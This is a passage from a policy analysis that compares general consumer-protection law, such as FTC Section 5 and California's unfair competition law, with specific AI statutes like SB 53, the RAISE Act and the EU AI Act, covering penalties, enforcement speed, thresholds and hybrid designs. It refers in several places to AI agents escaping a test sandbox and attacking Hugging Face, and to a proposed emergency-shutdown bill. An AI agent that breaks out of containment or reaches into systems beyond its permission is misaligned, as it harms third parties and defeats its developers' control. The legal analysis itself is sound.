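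The general law handled an unforeseen event as the economic theory predicts a standard will. But a better definition would largely fix SB 53's failure here, and OpenAI has asked for one. On 21 August it urged California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, and to cover conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The request seems to have led to nothing before the session ended, since new bills address the same gap. On 7 December, California lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and plans for emergency shutdowns, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Washenko (2026) reported in *California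 bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that a related bill, the Assure Act, would put independent auditors in the big companies and extend the state's rules to model development.

### What the FTC can make a company pay

For about forty years the FTC got refunds for consumers by asking federal judges for injunctions and adding a request for the money. The Supreme Court unanimously ended the practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), overturning an order for Scott Tucker to repay $1.27 billion. Between 2008 and 2012 his payday-loan companies had made more than five million loans on misleading terms, which brought in about $1.3 billion in deceptive charges. The provision the FTC had used mentions only injunctions, which stop future conduct. Congress had provided for refunds separately, in Section 19, with conditions that the FTC had been able to skip.

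The FTC told Congress that it had returned $11.2 billion to nearly ten million people in the previous five years, much of it through the power the Court took away. In 2021 the House voted to restore that power, but the Senate did not.

Section 19 of the FTC Act leaves the agency two ways to get money. If a company broke a specific FTC rule, the agency can sue for refunds or damages within three years. If the company broke only Section 5, the agency must first win before its own commissioners, wait for any appeals to end, and then persuade a judge that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". Running a careless test would seldom meet that standard, even if the developer's AI agents ruined someone else's business.

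Fines are subject to similar conditions. The FTC can ask a court for civil penalties when a company breaks an existing order, knowingly breaks an FTC rule, knowingly repeats conduct that the FTC has condemned in a contested case, or violates one of several statutes that carry such penalties. The children's privacy law is one of them, which is why WW International had to pay a penalty and Everalbum did not. In January 2025 the FTC set the maximum at $53,088 per violation. If a company under an order leaves a single fault uncorrected for a year and a judge counts each day as a separate violation, the penalty could reach about $19 million. No FTC rule covers the testing or containment of AI agents, so a developer that carelessly let an agent escape would face no penalty under Section 5 for the first escape.

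States have more to bargain with than the FTC, partly because some can add a specific statute to the general one. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion to settle claims that it had used facial recognition on people's photographs without their consent. Texas had sued under its general law on deceptive practices and a biometric privacy law that allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The FTC collected nothing from Everalbum in a case that was also about facial recognition on users' photographs. Meta is far richer than Everalbum, so the comparison overstates Texas's advantage, but the FTC could not have demanded a first-offence penalty from Meta under Section 5 alone.

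Some of the specific AI laws also have low penalties. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, about 26 minutes of revenue, while the EU maximum is $600 million, about 11 days. A California fine might embarrass such a company, but it would not change the calculation Shavell describes, in which a company skips a precaution because it could never be made to pay for a disaster. The SB 53 maximum for one violation is still 400 times the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law, but total penalties under the general law could be higher if a judge counted each person who received a false claim as a separate violation.

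The FTC also has a small staff. In May 2025 Ferguson told a House committee that the agency had shrunk from about 1,300 employees to about 1,200 and was heading for 1,100. It had more than 1,700 in 1979. These employees also review mergers, investigate telephone fraud and enforce Section 5 in every other industry it covers. A specific AI law does not automatically provide staff either, and SB 53 sends its reports to an emergency office that mainly handles fires, floods and earthquakes.

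### How long each route takes

| Route | Starting point | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfairness case against Qchex | The website opens, 2000 | Appeals court upholds liability, May 2010 | About 10 years |
| California's case against OpenAI | Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Complaint, 16 November 2026 | 4 months |
| SB 53 | Introduced 7 January 2025 | In force 1 January 2026 | Just under 12 months |
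| RAISE Act | Introduced March 2025 | In force 1 January 2027 | About 22 months |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Commission can enforce, August 2026 | 5 years and 3 months |

The FTC sued Qchex in September 2006, after the site had been printing unverified cheques for six years. The trial court gave judgment two years later, and the appeal took less than two more. Most of the delay came before the FTC sued, and in 2026 the states showed that they could make that part much shorter.

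How long legislation took depends on where the count begins. Senator Scott Wiener added the transparency duties to SB 53 on 9 July 2025, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, and they became law in less than six months. But SB 53 replaced SB 1047, which he had introduced in February 2024, and counting from then, the process took nearly two years. The EU's original proposal did not cover general-purpose models. The European Parliament added duties for them in June 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous, so the relevant figure for the EU is about three years.

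Bonta's complaint took four months, but it is only an accusation, and developers still don't know whether the Unfair Competition Law required a better sandbox. Comparing four months with twelve therefore doesn't show that the general law is three times as fast. The Qchex case is a better guide to how long an answer takes. SB 53 gave large developers definite duties from a known date, whether or not anything had gone wrong, but it has apparently led to no enforcement action in eleven months. Enforcers seem able to respond to a new event sooner under the general law, but a state legislature seems quicker to tell an industry what it must do.

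### The case against specific laws

The two American thresholds are both 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's is ten times lower. By common estimates, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so it would have been above the EU threshold and well below the American ones. Nobody has shown that models become dangerous at either threshold. Revenue is an odder test, because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell would be exempt from most of SB 53, however capable its models were.

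Officials need a way to correct such thresholds. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. The California Legislature removed that power and instead told the Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, but lawmakers can ignore them. New York lets a regulator write rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The EU is the most flexible, because its AI Office can exempt a model above the threshold or cover one below it. The EU threshold is therefore a presumption, which brings back some of the uncertainty of a standard.

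SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee acknowledged in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what they disclose. A company could satisfy much of the law by publishing a weak plan and following it. Because a broken commitment can cost up to $1 million, the company's lawyers have a reason to make the next plan vaguer. The law also requires a summary of "any assessment" of the risks from internal models but sets no minimum for the assessment, so, as Arnold and Llerena point out, a company has an incentive to do less of it.

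Illinois's audits only partly address this. METR notes that the auditor will check whether a company wrote, published and followed its framework, not whether its models are safe. Legislators removed California's audit requirement, which would have begun in 2030, from SB 53 in the same round of amendments that raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. This is a recurring weakness of specific laws, because each duty appears in the text and an affected company knows exactly what to ask legislators to delete.

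Defenders of SB 53 reply that its purpose was disclosure, which would provide evidence for better laws later. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, describe a dilemma in which acting early may entrench bad policy and waiting may leave people exposed. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. That is a good defence of a first statute, and the Hugging Face attack, the most informative AI accident of the year, is a fair test of it. The attack produced no mandatory report, so in that case the law did not provide the evidence that justified it. Ziosi and colleagues say that California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

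Companies can challenge a specific AI law in court before anyone enforces it. A California law required developers of generative AI to publish a description of their training data from January 2026. xAI sued three days before the deadline. It argued that the law would expose its trade secrets and force it to speak against its will, and that the law did not make clear how much detail to give. In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, mainly because the company had not shown specifically which secrets it would lose.

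SB 53 is probably easier to defend than that result suggests because it lets companies redact trade secrets, but the compelled-speech argument is more serious. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for the social network X against a California law that made platforms report how they defined and moderated hate speech and disinformation. The judges thought the reports required companies to take positions on contested subjects. A developer could make the same argument about having to publish its views on catastrophic risk. The state would answer that test results and security measures are facts about a product, and that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily.

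Section 5 of the FTC Act is harder to challenge as a whole than a new AI law, because the courts upheld it long ago. Companies instead challenge its use in individual cases, as Wyndham and LabMD did, and those cases took years too.

An FTC policy statement cannot pre-empt SB 53, for the reasons critics gave in July, but an Act of Congress could. Congress has not been eager to do so. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The consultancy KPMG thinks the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois could amount to a national standard in practice.

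The California Legislature prepared for a federal law by letting the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal reporting requirement as equivalent to the state's if it is at least as strict, so that companies don't have to report everything twice. General consumer protection law is less likely to be displaced by federal law, because if Congress displaced every state's ban on deceptive practices to help AI companies, it would also help deceptive businesses in every other industry. But a broadly worded federal AI law could still bar states from applying those bans to the design of models.

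### Hybrid designs

Congress has often tied a specific duty to the FTC's general power, usually by providing that a breach of the new law counts as a breach of an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices. The agency can then seek penalties for a first violation and refunds under Section 19, and it does not have to prove injury or weigh benefits.

The Take It Down Act of 2025 is the nearest example for AI. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. A platform that fails to comply is treated as having broken an FTC rule, and Congress extended the FTC's authority over this duty to non-profit organisations, which Section 5 does not normally reach. A similar provision could make it an unfair practice to conceal an AI agent's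 escape or to release a powerful model without a way to shut it down. California gets a similar result without such a provision, because its Unfair Competition Law already covers "unlawful" acts.

The weakness of this design is that it depends on the FTC for enforcement. If the FTC is short of staff, or if the president tells it to leave the industry alone, a definite duty changes less than it should. Letting state attorneys general enforce the federal duty would help. Congress did this for children's privacy, where states can sue in federal court alongside the FTC.

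**Safe harbours** protect companies that follow an approved set of precautions. The children's privacy law treats a company that complies with FTC-approved industry guidelines as complying with the FTC's rule. Since 2018, Ohio has offered businesses a defence against lawsuits by data breach victims if they followed a recognised cybersecurity framework. The EU's code works similarly, because a developer that signs and follows it has a ready way to show that it complies with the Act.

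A safe harbour would largely answer Wyndham's complaint about fair notice and give judges a list to check. But if SB 53 had protected every developer that published a framework and followed it, OpenAI could have answered Bonta's unfairness claim by citing its framework, after an accident that SB 53 didn't even require it to report. A safer version would protect companies only against penalties, and only for risks that the approved precautions address. Courts could still order changes after something new goes wrong.

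Rule-making power would let an agency fill in the details and revise them. The FTC already has some under the Magnuson-Moss procedure. That procedure took up to nine years in the 1970s, but the FTC completed its rule against fake reviews in under two years, from November 2022 to August 2024. In July 2025, however, a federal appeals court struck down the FTC's rule on cancelling subscriptions because the agency had skipped a required preliminary analysis of costs and benefits. The FTC would also have to show that careless testing is prevalent, which is hard when only a handful of companies build frontier models. The incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed would help.

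Congress can remove these obstacles for a particular subject. When it passed the children's privacy law in October 1998, it told the FTC to write the rule through the simpler procedure that most agencies use. The rule took effect 18 months later, in April 2000. An equivalent law for AI could set the main duties and let the agency decide which incidents companies must report, how quickly, and which models to cover. In the earlier worked example, cheaper revisions of this kind cut the number of cases at which a rule pays for itself by more than half.

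The FTC may not be the right agency. Ferguson doesn't want the job, and the commissioners who proposed that correcting a model for bias might be deceptive would gain the power to write such views into binding rules. Courts would review those rules, and a later commission would have to repeat the whole procedure to repeal them, so they would be more stable than a policy statement but harder to remove if they were bad. New York has given the task to its Department of Financial Services, which has experience examining banks and insurers but no special history with AI. From January the department will be able to require reports from the same companies that California regulates, under a nearly identical definition of an incident. If agents escape from another test in 2027, the department's rules may be the quickest way to find out whether a regulator can fix that definition without going back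 to the legislature.
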